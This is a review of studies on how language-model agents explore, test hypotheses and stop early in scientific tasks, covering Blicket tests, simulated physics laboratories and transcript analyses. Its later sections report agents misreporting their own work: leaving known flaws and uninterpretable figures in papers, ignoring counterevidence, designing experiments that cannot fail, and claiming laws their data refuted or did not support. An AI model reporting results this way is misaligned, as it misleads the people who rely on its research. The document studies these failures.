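The Blicket test lets researchers distinguish between choosing poor tests and misreading good ones. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns it into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. Under the OR rule, one blicket is enough to light the machine, while the AND rule requires both. With eight objects, the agent has 512 combinations of blickets and rule to consider. It adds or removes one object at a time and can stop at any point within the 32-step limit.

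The models did worse under the AND rule, although it was no harder for an ideal player. A program that always took the step it expected to be most informative identified the blickets every time, in about the same number of steps under either rule. Some models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, sometimes explored less efficiently than a program that moved objects at random.

GX-Chen and colleagues then gave the models the ideal program's record, which contained enough evidence to determine the answer. All of them improved under the AND rule, so poor choice of tests had been part of the problem. But only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR because it misinterpreted the conclusive evidence.

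To counter the models' preference for OR, one remedy had the agent first write down a varied list of hypotheses, treat them all as equally likely, and then choose steps that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses on the list, the agent did as well under AND as under OR.

Human adults share this preference when they only watch the machine. Four-year-olds are more willing than adults to accept an AND rule when the evidence points to one. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the adult habit from text written by adults. However, adults did much better in a later experiment that let them choose their own tests, which complicates the comparison. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults could test any combination of four objects. Under the AND rule, 34 of 51 identified both the blickets and the rule, and 48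 of 51 did so under the OR rule.

The same study found large differences between models. GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 AND episodes and all 24 OR episodes. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved every OR episode but only eight AND episodes, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 18 OR episodes and six AND episodes. AND rules are easy to miss because a machine that lights up with objects A and B on it might need both, or either one alone might be enough. The player has to take one away to find out.

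Here the players decided when to stop, so the results are also relevant to premature submission. Adults who solved the AND version ran 11.2 tests on average. The average for all adults was 9.6, so those who failed must have averaged only about six. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in the AND episodes it solved. But running more tests was not enough by itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only ten AND episodes, averaging 13.8 tests in those.

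GX-Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with eight objects, where models that took fewer steps scored higher. They take this as a sign that models can detect to some extent when they have explored enough. But the comparison is across different models, prompts and rules, so the result may just reflect better models finishing sooner.

### Games of search and exploration

Other games have no rule to guess and instead test whether a model explores widely enough. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), one task was to find the highest point of an unknown function by querying its value at chosen points. Models often settled early on a local peak and spent most of their remaining queries near it, much as the enzyme agent took its last measurement among its earlier ones. Simple scripted strategies beat the models on every task and at every budget, although the detailed analysis was of a small model,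 Qwen2.5-7B.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compares people and language models on Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to create new ones. Only about one combination in 75 works. In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and the reasoning model o1 discovered 177. Most models tended to pick elements they had seldom used. People also favoured elements likely to open up many further combinations, and o1 did so even more strongly.

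The title refers to an explanation that Pan and colleagues based on the internal layers of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through 80 successive layers. They could best predict its choice of element from layer 1. The signal for how little it had used an element was strongest in layer 2, while the signal for an element's potential did not peak until layer 72. They infer that the model selects an element before it has taken potential into account.

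This is weak evidence, because a model that mostly picks seldom-used elements will make choices that match an early signal for seldom-used elements, wherever in the network it decides. Also, when the researchers switched off the late signal, the model relied on potential even less, so that signal must have influenced its choices somewhat. The o1 result is firmer, and it agrees with the number puzzle, where extended reasoning also helped.

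In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure poor exploration from an agent's moves alone. The agent moves around a partly visible grid, finds tasks, and completes them in the right order to reach a goal. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. When there are several useful destinations, going in circles over familiar ground is also an error. An error counts as an exploration error if the only useful destinations are unvisited squares, as an exploitation error if the only ones are tasks the agent has found and could now complete, and as both if both kinds of destination are available.

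Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for less than 1%. Park and colleagues recognise that much of this result follows from the design, because an agent cannot reach a goal it has not found.

In the scaffold experiments, adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. Giving it an organised record of the squares it had visited and the tasks it had found raised the rate to 93%, and the same record raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 52% to 89%. These agents had been revisiting squares largely because they lost track of where they had been, so poor record-keeping can look like a reluctance to explore.

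### What a yes-or-no puzzle leaves out

The number puzzle works well for testing whether a model prefers positive tests, because tests carry no penalty and the feedback is always correct. It cannot detect premature submission, though, because every episode in *Failing to Falsify* lasted 45 rounds whatever the model believed, and a correct guess counted even if the model dropped it in the next round. The versions of the Blicket test in which players choose when to stop are better for detecting premature submission.

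These puzzles may also be too easy for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best-performing models on the number puzzle and in the 2026 Blicket study, both date from 2025. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in every grid-world episode. A low score from GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about current agents, and a high score from a newer one shows only that it can handle a small problem with a known form. The player knows that there is a simple rule about three numbers, or that some of the objects on the table light the machine, whereas in research the right explanation may involve something that nobody has thought to measure.

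*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that no existing test for AI scientists explicitly includes measurement error, selection bias (data from an unrepresentative sample) or hidden confounders (unmeasured factors that affect both the supposed cause and its effect). All three give an agent room to explain away an unwelcome result.

Noise also changes which tests are useful. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory search for the best candidate in which every measurement is noisy, so a high reading may be due to luck. Repeating a measurement on the current favourite is therefore often sensible, but three of the five models did so too often, using most of their allotted measurements on repeats. Another model repeated too little on one of the simulated problems, relying on single readings. On that problem, every model's final choice was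 worse than that of a basic scripted strategy.

The three models that repeated too much had run short of new candidates worth trying. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, they repeated less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data.

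## Simulated laboratories with a hidden law

In simulated laboratories, the agent often has to run experiments to find a hidden, altered law of physics. It can submit only one answer and chooses when to submit it, so researchers can detect premature submission, which they could not do with the number puzzle.

### Three kinds of altered world

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changes the exponents or operations in 12 familiar laws of physics. In one altered law of gravity, force falls with distance as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The changes stop models from answering from memory. Three models that had to guess the altered laws without data got none right.

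The benchmark has 108 altered laws, each in three set-ups, making 324 tasks. In the simplest set-up, the agent directly measures the quantity that the law predicts. In the other two, it measures something that depends on that quantity. For example, to find the altered law for the speed of sound, it sends a pulse towards a wall at a known distance and measures how long the echo takes to return.

The agent has ten rounds and can take up to 20 measurements in each. The measurements contain no noise in the main experiments. The run ends when the agent submits a formula. A language model, which agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs, judges whether the formula has the same form as the true law, ignoring the values of constants. The evaluators also calculate how closely the formula's predictions match the true values.

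*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 worlds that depart further from textbook physics. Some have invisible particles, forces that change over time, or a steady drift in one direction. The agent releases test particles, chooses when to measure them, and receives their positions and velocities, with 5% noise in the positions. It has up to 16 rounds and can use a tool to fit the constants in its formula to the data.

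At the end, the agent submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move. To pass, the program must predict the paths of new particles with an error below 0.1, adjusted for how far particles travel in each world. The explanation must also score at least 0.9 out of 1 from a language-model judge that follows a human-written marking guide.

In both benchmarks, the agent is told that it is looking for a law and that physics may be different. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) withheld this information. Their framework, LongChang, places the agent in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes, where it is asked to explore freely and report what it learns. The agent can push, throw and hold objects, or build its own apparatus. It has up to 100 turns and may stop at any time.

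Fourteen of LongChang's scenes each have one altered physical law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly. A fifteenth scene has ordinary physics and serves as a control. A report counts as a discovery only if it states the altered law correctly and the agent's experiments support every claim in the report.

### Why a code interpreter lowered some scores

Zheng and colleagues ran every NewtonBench task with and without a code interpreter, which lets the agent run Python programs. They intended the interpreter to take over the arithmetic, so that scores would depend more on skill at discovery. All five models that scored below 40% without the interpreter improved with it, while all six that scored above 40% got worse. The table shows average scores over all tasks for six of the eleven models.

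| Model | Correct laws, without code → with code | Rounds used | Measurements taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.9% → 73.3% | 2.9 → 5.3 | 29 → 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% → 63.7% | 3.1 → 6.2 | 15 → 11 |
| GPT-5-mini | 53.1% → 48.1% | 2.6 → 5.2 | 21 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% → 40.9% | 5.1 → 8.5 | 23 → 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4% → 37.4% | 3.5 → 5.8 | 20 → 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% → 18.9% | 7.6 → 9.5 | 81 → 31 |

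The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The drops for Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini are clearer.

Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that weak models use code for calculations they could not otherwise do, while strong models use it to fit curves. A strong model may find a formula that fits fairly well and stop looking for a better one. In line with this, GPT-5-mini used a larger share of its code for fitting functions than GPT-4.1 did. The researchers also counted words in the models' reasoning and found that when Gemini 2.5 Flash could run code even once, phrases such as "what if" became much rarer relative to words such as "verify". They call this evidence suggestive because it shows only a correlation.

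Another possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 Flash often ran out of rounds instead of settling early, since running code takes up a round that the agent could have used for an experiment. With code, it used more rounds but took fewer measurements. In *Explore, Then Commit*, which tests a different system on NewtonBench, Mandve and Fernando (2026) report that 16 of their 72 standard runs with an interpreter reached the limit. Running out of rounds can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's score had already dropped when it was allowed to use code only once, which would take up only one round.

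In two runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find how heat depends on mass m, specific heat c and temperature change ΔT. The textbook law is mcΔT, but in the simulated world heat was proportional to m × c^2.5 × ΔT. In the run without code, the agent divided the heat by mΔT and got about 1 when c was 1, 5.7 when c was 2, and 101,330 when c was 100. It worked out that c to the power of about 2.5 fit all three values, checked this with a new experiment, and submitted the correct law.

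In the run with code, the agent also started from the textbook law. Its first program showed that the heat was 2.76 times that law's prediction when c was 2, and 1,015 times the prediction when c was 100. An extra factor of c^1.5 would have given 2.83 and 1,000, so the agent could have found the answer from these results. Instead it tested simple variations such as c² and ΔT², all of which failed. It then noted that it had used all its turns and submitted the textbook law, which its data had already refuted.

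This agent failed because it didn't consider a fractional power. It never found a formula that fitted, and it submitted the familiar law only when it had no turns left. Its submission was therefore not premature, and it had not settled for a formula that was good enough.

### Better predictions without a better explanation

In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% at least once in five. None of the other nine models passed more than 9.1% of the worlds in five attempts, and four passed none. GPT-5.5 passed fewer worlds than Opus 4.7 but made the most accurate predictions, with a typical error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Opus 4.7.

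Wiemann and colleagues also varied the budget, giving the two leading models 2, 4, 8 or 16 rounds. Opus 4.7 improved on every measure each time the budget increased. GPT-5.5 started well ahead, but its explanations and pass rate did not improve significantly beyond four rounds, although its prediction error continued to fall. They think GPT-5.5 tends to choose a law early and then refine its constants.

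Early stopping alone would not produce this pattern. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, so it must have used at least some of its extra rounds. A larger budget gave it more data for fitting the same kind of law, much as more measurements between 1 and 3 would have given the enzyme agent a more precise slope for its straight line.

Some of the gap between prediction and explanation may come from how the explanations were marked. In one world, the force came from a "fractional" version of the usual equation for gravity. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 because it missed the fractional equation. In two dimensions, one version of that equation produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The agent's formula may therefore have been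 right, and it may have lost marks for not knowing the theory behind it.

### Choosing an experiment that could expose the error

Two runs by Opus 4.7 show how much can depend on the choice of experiment. Both used the same DiscoverPhysics world and differed only in the random seed, which affects the model's choice of words. In that world, one particle attracted or repelled another with a force proportional to cos(πt/2)/r, where t is time and r is the distance between them. The force started as an attraction, fell to zero at t = 1, reached full strength as a repulsion at t = 2, and returned to its starting value at t = 4.

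In the successful run, the agent began with a broad set of measurements and noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating. In the second round, it measured over much longer times. In the third, it concluded that the force changed with time and asked the tool to fit a formula. It checked the fit in the fourth round and submitted the correct law.

The other run also began with a broad set of measurements. From the particles' behaviour at short times, the agent guessed a constant 1/r force. It then measured at very short times, where the change in the force was too small to detect. In the third round it asked for a fit, but the tool returned an error. In the fourth it measured at even shorter times, and in the fifth it submitted its original guess, with 11 of its 16 rounds unused.

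At t = 0.1, the true force is still about 99% of its starting value, so a constant force predicts almost the same motion. The agent therefore weakened its tests by moving to shorter times. To find the error, it only needed to check its law's prediction at t = 2, not a case where the law predicted "no". The law predicts attraction at t = 2, but the particle was being pushed away.

This run combined self-confirming exploration with premature submission. Submitting later would not have helped if the agent had kept testing only short times, because eleven more such rounds would have left it with the same wrong law. One round at longer times could have exposed the error, even if the agent had then stopped.

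Wiemann and colleagues measured how well agents choose experiments by comparing runs in which the agent chose the particles' starting conditions with runs in which a program chose them at random. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own choices, and Opus 4.7 benefited more. Choosing their own starting conditions made little difference for the open-source models. Those models may choose experiments no better than chance, or they may be unable to make use of a good experiment.

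LongChang gives an example of a well-chosen test. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. The balls might have been swapping colours, or each might have been switching between red and blue by itself. More collisions between red and blue balls could not have settled the question, because both explanations predict the same result. GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls, which should both stay red if balls swap colours and both turn blue if each one switches. They stayed red, which fits the swapping explanation.

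### What agents do with a larger budget

Yang and colleagues ran each of 12 models three times in every LongChang scene. GPT-6-Astra made seven discoveries in its 42 runs with altered physics (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. In the table, the figures for turns and early stopping also include the ordinary-physics scene. A run counts as stopping early if it ends before the 100-turn limit.

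| Model | Average turns used | Runs stopped early | Correct law | Claims supported | Discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 39.3 | 100% | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8 | 100% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42.3 | 100% | 7.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 91.6 | 97.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.6 | 95.6% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 36.2 | 100% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
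| Kimi-K3 | 83.9 | 93.3% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7 | 95.6% | 0% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 10.9 | 100% | 0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 26.7 | 100% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Grok-4.7 | 85.2 | 24.4% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 45.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped after about 11 turns on average, which left little chance to follow up on its observations. But running longer did not by itself lead to discoveries, since Grok-4.7 stopped early least often and never found the correct law. GPT-6-Astra stopped early in every run and used fewer than half as many turns as Grok-4.7.

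In a separate comparison, the researchers limited GPT-6-Astra to either 100 or 500 turns. It used an average of 42.2 turns and made seven discoveries with the lower limit, and used an average of 41.4 turns and made six discoveries with the higher one. The limit of 100 was clearly not what stopped it. The experiment doesn't show whether 400 extra turns would have helped, because the agent never used them. Testing this would require making the agent continue or giving it a reason to.

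It is also unclear whether GPT-6-Astra was wrong to stop. Nobody had asked it to find a law, and almost all its reports kept to what its experiments supported. In one scene, it correctly reported that the red balls it tested attracted each other, but did not work out how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. That report was incomplete but did not present an untested law as established.

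NewtonBench gives clearer signs of premature submission, because its prompt tells the agent to explore fully and make the most of its rounds before submitting. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 without code averaged 3.9 of its ten rounds and was wrong about 60% of the time. On the easiest tasks it averaged only 2.4 rounds and was right 90% of the time, so using few rounds is not in itself a fault. The averages do not show how many rounds it used in the runs it got wrong. GPT-4.1 used about twice as many rounds on the hardest tasks and almost never found the law.

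### Questions and hypotheses the agents did not think of

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Astra a goal. In a new prompt, they told it that the room might have rules beyond ordinary physics, asked it to find and verify any such rules, and gave it a clue about the scene. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, and its average number of turns fell from 39.3 to 30.9. Taking away its ability to build apparatus lowered the rate to 4.8% but barely changed the number of turns.

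Each of these changes made a difference of only five discoveries in 42 runs, which could be due to chance. The first change also combined a goal with a clue, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the results suggest that knowing what to look for and having the means to test it may matter more than the number of turns.

In one scene, a force pushed the red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object in the room switched the force off for ten seconds. While holding the blue ball, GPT-6-Astra noticed the red ball start moving again. It postponed its planned collision, measured the delay, tested whether pushing the blue ball also reset it, and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its planned tests. It had never formed a hypothesis about the red ball, so it was not ignoring the restart to protect one.

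In DiscoverPhysics, the two leading models failed every run in a world with ten invisible sources of gravity. Neither model considered invisible sources in any of these runs. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles' pull stronger to account for the motion of distant particles, while GPT-5.5 replaced the individual sources with a smoother force. Both models also failed every run in a world with three kinds of particle, one of them repulsive. All ten submitted laws treated the particles as identical.

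An agent can also think of the right idea and dismiss it. In two runs in the world with three kinds of particle, Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles differed, then rejected this as overfitting, or fitting a pattern to noise. In the world with invisible sources, it once measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could explain, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. Noise and overfitting are real problems, so an agent can easily use them to dismiss a correct idea. The agent could have repeated the measurement to check whether the effect was real.

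### Sorting the failures

Wiemann and colleagues examined failed runs by the two leading models in the 11 publicly released worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 read the record of each run, summarised what went wrong, and assigned the failure to one main cause from a list of seven. The table gives the number of runs for each cause.

| What the agent failed to do | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
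| Design experiments that distinguish between hypotheses | 8 | 1 |
| Know when to keep experimenting | 3 | 0 |
| Tell a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on warning signs from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Write code that matched its reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Calculate motion accurately when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

Of the 50 failures, 15 came mainly from missing ideas, nine from weak experiments, and three from stopping too soon. In another eight, the agent misread or ignored evidence it already had. The remaining 15 were programming or calculation errors. In one of those, GPT-5.5 had found the correct force, but its program sent a particle far off course after the particle passed too close to the source.

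In one of the three runs that stopped too soon, set in the world with the oscillating force, Opus 4.7 submitted a law with a constant force after only two of its 16 rounds. In another, it submitted a law at round five with a constant of 0.060, although it had calculated that the value should be 0.159.

In one run, listed in the table as a weak experiment, Opus 4.7 concluded that a particle's mass had no effect on its acceleration, although it had never changed the mass while keeping everything else the same. GPT-5.5 ignored warning signs in the world with three kinds of particle. It asked for four fits in a row, and each left about the same large error. More fitting could not solve the problem, but the agent did not try a different kind of law.

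These counts probably understate how often agents stop too soon. The analysis counts each run under only one main cause, even a run with both weak tests and eleven unused rounds. Opus 4.7 also classified its own failures along with a competitor's. Most importantly, the analysis covers only runs with inaccurate predictions, so it leaves out any run that predicted well but gave the wrong explanation. GPT-5.5 would fail in this way if it chose a law early and then only refined it.

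The results still show that the same wrong answer can have different causes and need different remedies. Forcing an agent to use its whole budget would help only if the agent could think of a useful experiment. Better experiments may show that a law is wrong without suggesting the right one, as happened in the heat example. A list of possible laws would help an agent that lacks ideas, but not one that dismisses the evidence for the correct law as noise.

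### Discoveries in an ordinary room

LongChang's ordinary-physics scene tests whether agents report laws that do not exist. Yang and colleagues did not tell the agents that anything might be unusual. The judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from this scene (36.1%) because they claimed that physics was different or gave unsupported explanations of ordinary behaviour.

In one rejected report, DeepSeek-Flash claimed that a grey tile, which was only decoration, had less friction than the rest of the floor. It had given a ball equal pushes on and off the tile, and the ball had travelled further on the tile. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could explain the result. The agent needed to start the ball from rest each time to make a fair comparison.

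The judge rejected all three reports from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi-K3, although both models averaged more than 80 turns across the scenes. It rejected none from GPT-6-Astra, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Luna, Qwen3-Max or Gemini 3.7 Flash. An agent that explores for about 11 turns has little opportunity to make a false claim, so a clean record does not always indicate careful testing. This control measures a different risk from the altered scenes, and a level of caution that helps an agent on one could hurt it on the other.

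### What the simulators leave out

The laws in NewtonBench are short formulas with named variables. Zheng and colleagues prove that a finite number of noise-free measurements is enough to identify each one, a guarantee that researchers studying real systems don't have.

Experiments in simulators are also unusually reliable. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are small and have no systematic instrument errors, only random noise. Even small random errors can matter, though. In NewtonBench, adding noise at the lowest level Zheng and colleagues tried, 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%.

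An agent told that physics may be different has much less reason to trust a familiar law. In real research, a strong prior in favour of established physics is usually sensible, and Chauhan's matched familiar and altered worlds are better suited to studying the effect of that prior. The consequences of an agent's choices are also unrealistic, because experiments within the budget carry no penalty and a wrong law does little harm.

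NewtonBench's scores are also dated, since the strongest model it tested was GPT-5. LongChang is more recent, but only one of the 12 models it tested made any discoveries, so it gives little information about what separates good explorers from slightly better ones.

A correct law does not show that the agent learned it from its experiments, either. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in seven of its 42 LongChang runs, almost as many as GPT-6-Astra, but the judge found that none of its reports had adequate support. Scoring only the final law would make the two models look nearly equal. Researchers can find out whether an agent's conclusion depends on its evidence only by changing the evidence and checking whether the conclusion changes.

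## Does the conclusion depend on the evidence? Altered data and transcripts

Transcripts are the easiest place to check whether agents ignore their evidence, because every run produces one. Two studies in 2026 searched hundreds of transcripts for signs of poor reasoning and found many.

### Turning a transcript into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four of them, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify the ions in a solution by adding reagents, or infer the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between. The agents used three models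 from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B), each in two simple scaffolds. ReAct has the model write out its reasoning alongside each action, and the other scaffold accepts structured tool calls.

To study the reasoning, the researchers analysed 626 of the ReAct transcripts. A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 again) labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements about evidence, or commitments to an answer, and quoted the words that justified each label. In a second pass through each transcript, it linked the steps to form a graph. The links show when a test addresses a hypothesis, when evidence informs or contradicts one, and when a later hypothesis updates an earlier one. Many faults in the reasoning appear in the graph as missing links.

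| Pattern | What the agent did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs never updated | Revised no hypothesis at any point | 71% |
| Evidence not taken up | Collected a result and never used it | 68% |
| Untested claim | Stated a hypothesis and ran no test of it | 53% |
| Revision after refutation | Replaced a hypothesis because of the evidence | 26% |
| Several independent tests | Tested one hypothesis in more than one way | 7% |

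Untested claims were more common in the three hypothesis-driven domains, at 63%. Unused evidence was less common there, at 60% compared with 82% in the procedural domains.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester. It soon attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. Nearly a quarter of the transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contained a contradiction that the agent never resolved.

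### How much the rates depend on the definitions

A transcript counts towards a rate if the pattern occurs in it at least once, and every tool response counts as evidence, including a list of files. An agent that makes more tool calls therefore has more chances to leave evidence unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and tended to make the most tool calls, left evidence unused in 81% of its transcripts, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the most likely to revise a hypothesis after a refutation, in 41% of transcripts, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. The rate of beliefs that never changed is also hard to interpret, because it can include agents whose first hypothesis was correct and who had nothing to update.

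The labelling model had instructions to leave out any link the text did not explicitly support. If an agent used a result without mentioning it, the graph would show that result as ignored. Three experts reviewed the labels and links in 25 transcripts and agreed with about 96% of them. However, they appear to have marked existing labels as right or wrong. This is a weak check for links the model missed, and the high rates come from missing links.

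The patterns most similar to premature submission and self-confirming exploration were much rarer. Depending on the model, agents committed to a hypothesis without first testing it in 5% to 11% of transcripts, and committed without any contradicting evidence on record in 6% to 13%. The definitions are narrow, so these figures don't show that the faults are rare. The enzyme agent, for example, would not count as committing without a test, because it checked its straight line at a concentration of 2.5. The labelling model was also supposed to record an unstated commitment only if the agent seemed to be refusing to change an answer that lacked full support.

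### Starting an agent partway through a successful run

Ríos-García's team also had new agents continue from part of an earlier run, including its reasoning, tool calls and results. The earlier run had either succeeded or failed, and the new agent received either its first one or two steps or nearly all of it.

In procedural tasks, agents given only one or two steps from a successful run succeeded more often than agents starting from scratch. In spectroscopy, ion identification and synthesis planning, the early steps did not help, and agents did better only when they received all but the last step or two.

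Ríos-García and colleagues infer that better context cannot make up for a base model that reasons badly. Their experiment only weakly supports this. The first two steps of an ion identification probably contain little more than a list of the available reagents, which would not help a good reasoner much either. A nearly complete run already contains most of the evidence and the reasoning about it, so the new agent may only need to write down the answer. The reported success rates also do not show whether agents given part of an earlier run handled evidence any better.

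Success was also unreliable. In spectroscopy and ion identification, an agent had less than a 5% chance of solving the same task in every one of four to six attempts.

In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated which factors best explain whether an agent succeeds. They first used sets of questions to measure each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then used the results to predict success on the main tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

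The 1.5% figure measures success on the task, not whether the agent used its evidence. The two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model wrote down its actions, and neither made it test a hypothesis or respond to a contradiction. The figure is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds that enforce such checks, which other researchers have tried. The graphs can't show whether the scaffold affects evidence use, because they came from only one of the two. However, two experts labelled 773 transcripts by hand, and most of the behaviours they recorded varied more between models than between scaffolds.

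### Flaws that agents noticed and left in place

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers newer models and longer projects. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted 100 research tasks based on published work, producing 800 transcripts. In 70 of the tasks, the agent received a summary of what was known and an open question, with no score to aim for. It had to plan and carry out a study, write a paper and then review that paper. The other 30 tasks had a numerical target.

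The researchers compiled a list of 45 kinds of failure by reading transcripts. They then had another agent search each run's logs, code, data and report for problems and match them to the list. The table lists the kinds related to early stopping or attachment to an idea.

| Failure | What the agent did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flaw | Identified a serious flaw in its own review but did not fix it | 82.5% |
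| Unaddressed counterevidence | Acknowledged contrary evidence, then ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
| Unfalsifiable hypothesis | Designed experiments that were bound to succeed | 44.6% |
| Working backwards | Made the design and analysis fit an expected result | 39.2% |
| Confirmation bias | Focused on favourable data and ignored failed checks | 32.2% |
| Frame-lock | Considered only a narrow range of hypotheses | 23.0% |
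| Anchoring | Persisted with a failed approach instead of making a new plan | 20.2% |
| Premature termination | Gave up at the first sign of difficulty | 16.1% |

"Premature termination" is closer to abandonment than to premature submission, which has no category of its own.

In one example of confirmation bias, an agent created artificial data to test how well models could detect slipping. No model exceeded 85% accuracy, and the agent reported that its hypothesis had been refuted. In its draft, the agent called it plausible that the artificial data were harder than real data, but then dismissed this possibility with arguments that did not address it. The agent had good reason to take the possibility seriously, because accuracy had reached 100% on an earlier version of its data with larger slips. The negative result therefore depended on how hard the agent had made the task.

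An unfalsifiable hypothesis makes exploration self-confirming before any data come in. One agent, studying research on three related technologies, hypothesized that work combining all three was still an emerging field. It would reject this hypothesis only if more than half of the papers in its collection combined all three. It found that about 0.67% did, and its search terms made a share above half practically impossible.

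In the most common failure, however, the agent had already found the problem. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting heating and cooling loads had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, it wrote that the neural network was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

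Giving up early varied far more between models than confirmation bias did. GPT-5-mini gave up early in 44 of its 100 runs, compared with six for Claude Sonnet 5 and seven for Claude Opus 4.8. Yet confirmation bias appeared in 31 Sonnet runs and 37 Opus runs, compared with 24 for GPT-5-mini, which suggests that persistence alone does not prevent it. GPT-5-mini's lower count does not mean that it weighs evidence more fairly, because an agent that gives up early produces less analysis in which anyone could find bias.

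The frequencies are probably too high. The reviewing agent had instructions to find 25 to 40 separate problems in most runs, and a program rejected reviews that listed too few and required more in the next attempt. This requirement will lead it to include minor problems. The reviewing agent agreed fairly well overall with experts who labelled 50 of the same transcripts, but the study gives no figures for individual failures. The researchers are less confident in the categories that require judging the agent's reasoning, which include uncorrected flaws, frame-lock, anchoring and premature termination. They also acknowledge that limits on time and tokens may have caused some of the early stopping.

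The study attributes the failures to the models rather than the scaffolds because the same failures appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. However, each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight models used the same one. Running the same model in different scaffolds would have been a better test.

### Why a transcript cannot prove dependence

A transcript can show that an agent contradicted its own evidence, but it is harder to show that a sensible-looking answer came from the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that no examination of a single run can establish this.

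Suppose an agent compares the force at distances of 1 and 10, finds a ratio of 100, and reports the inverse-square law. It might have inferred the law from the ratio, or it might have settled on the law in advance. In the second case, it would have reported the same law after finding a ratio of 200 and blamed the instrument. When the ratio is 100, both kinds of agent could produce exactly the same transcript, so someone who sees only that transcript can't tell whether the conclusion depended on the measurement.

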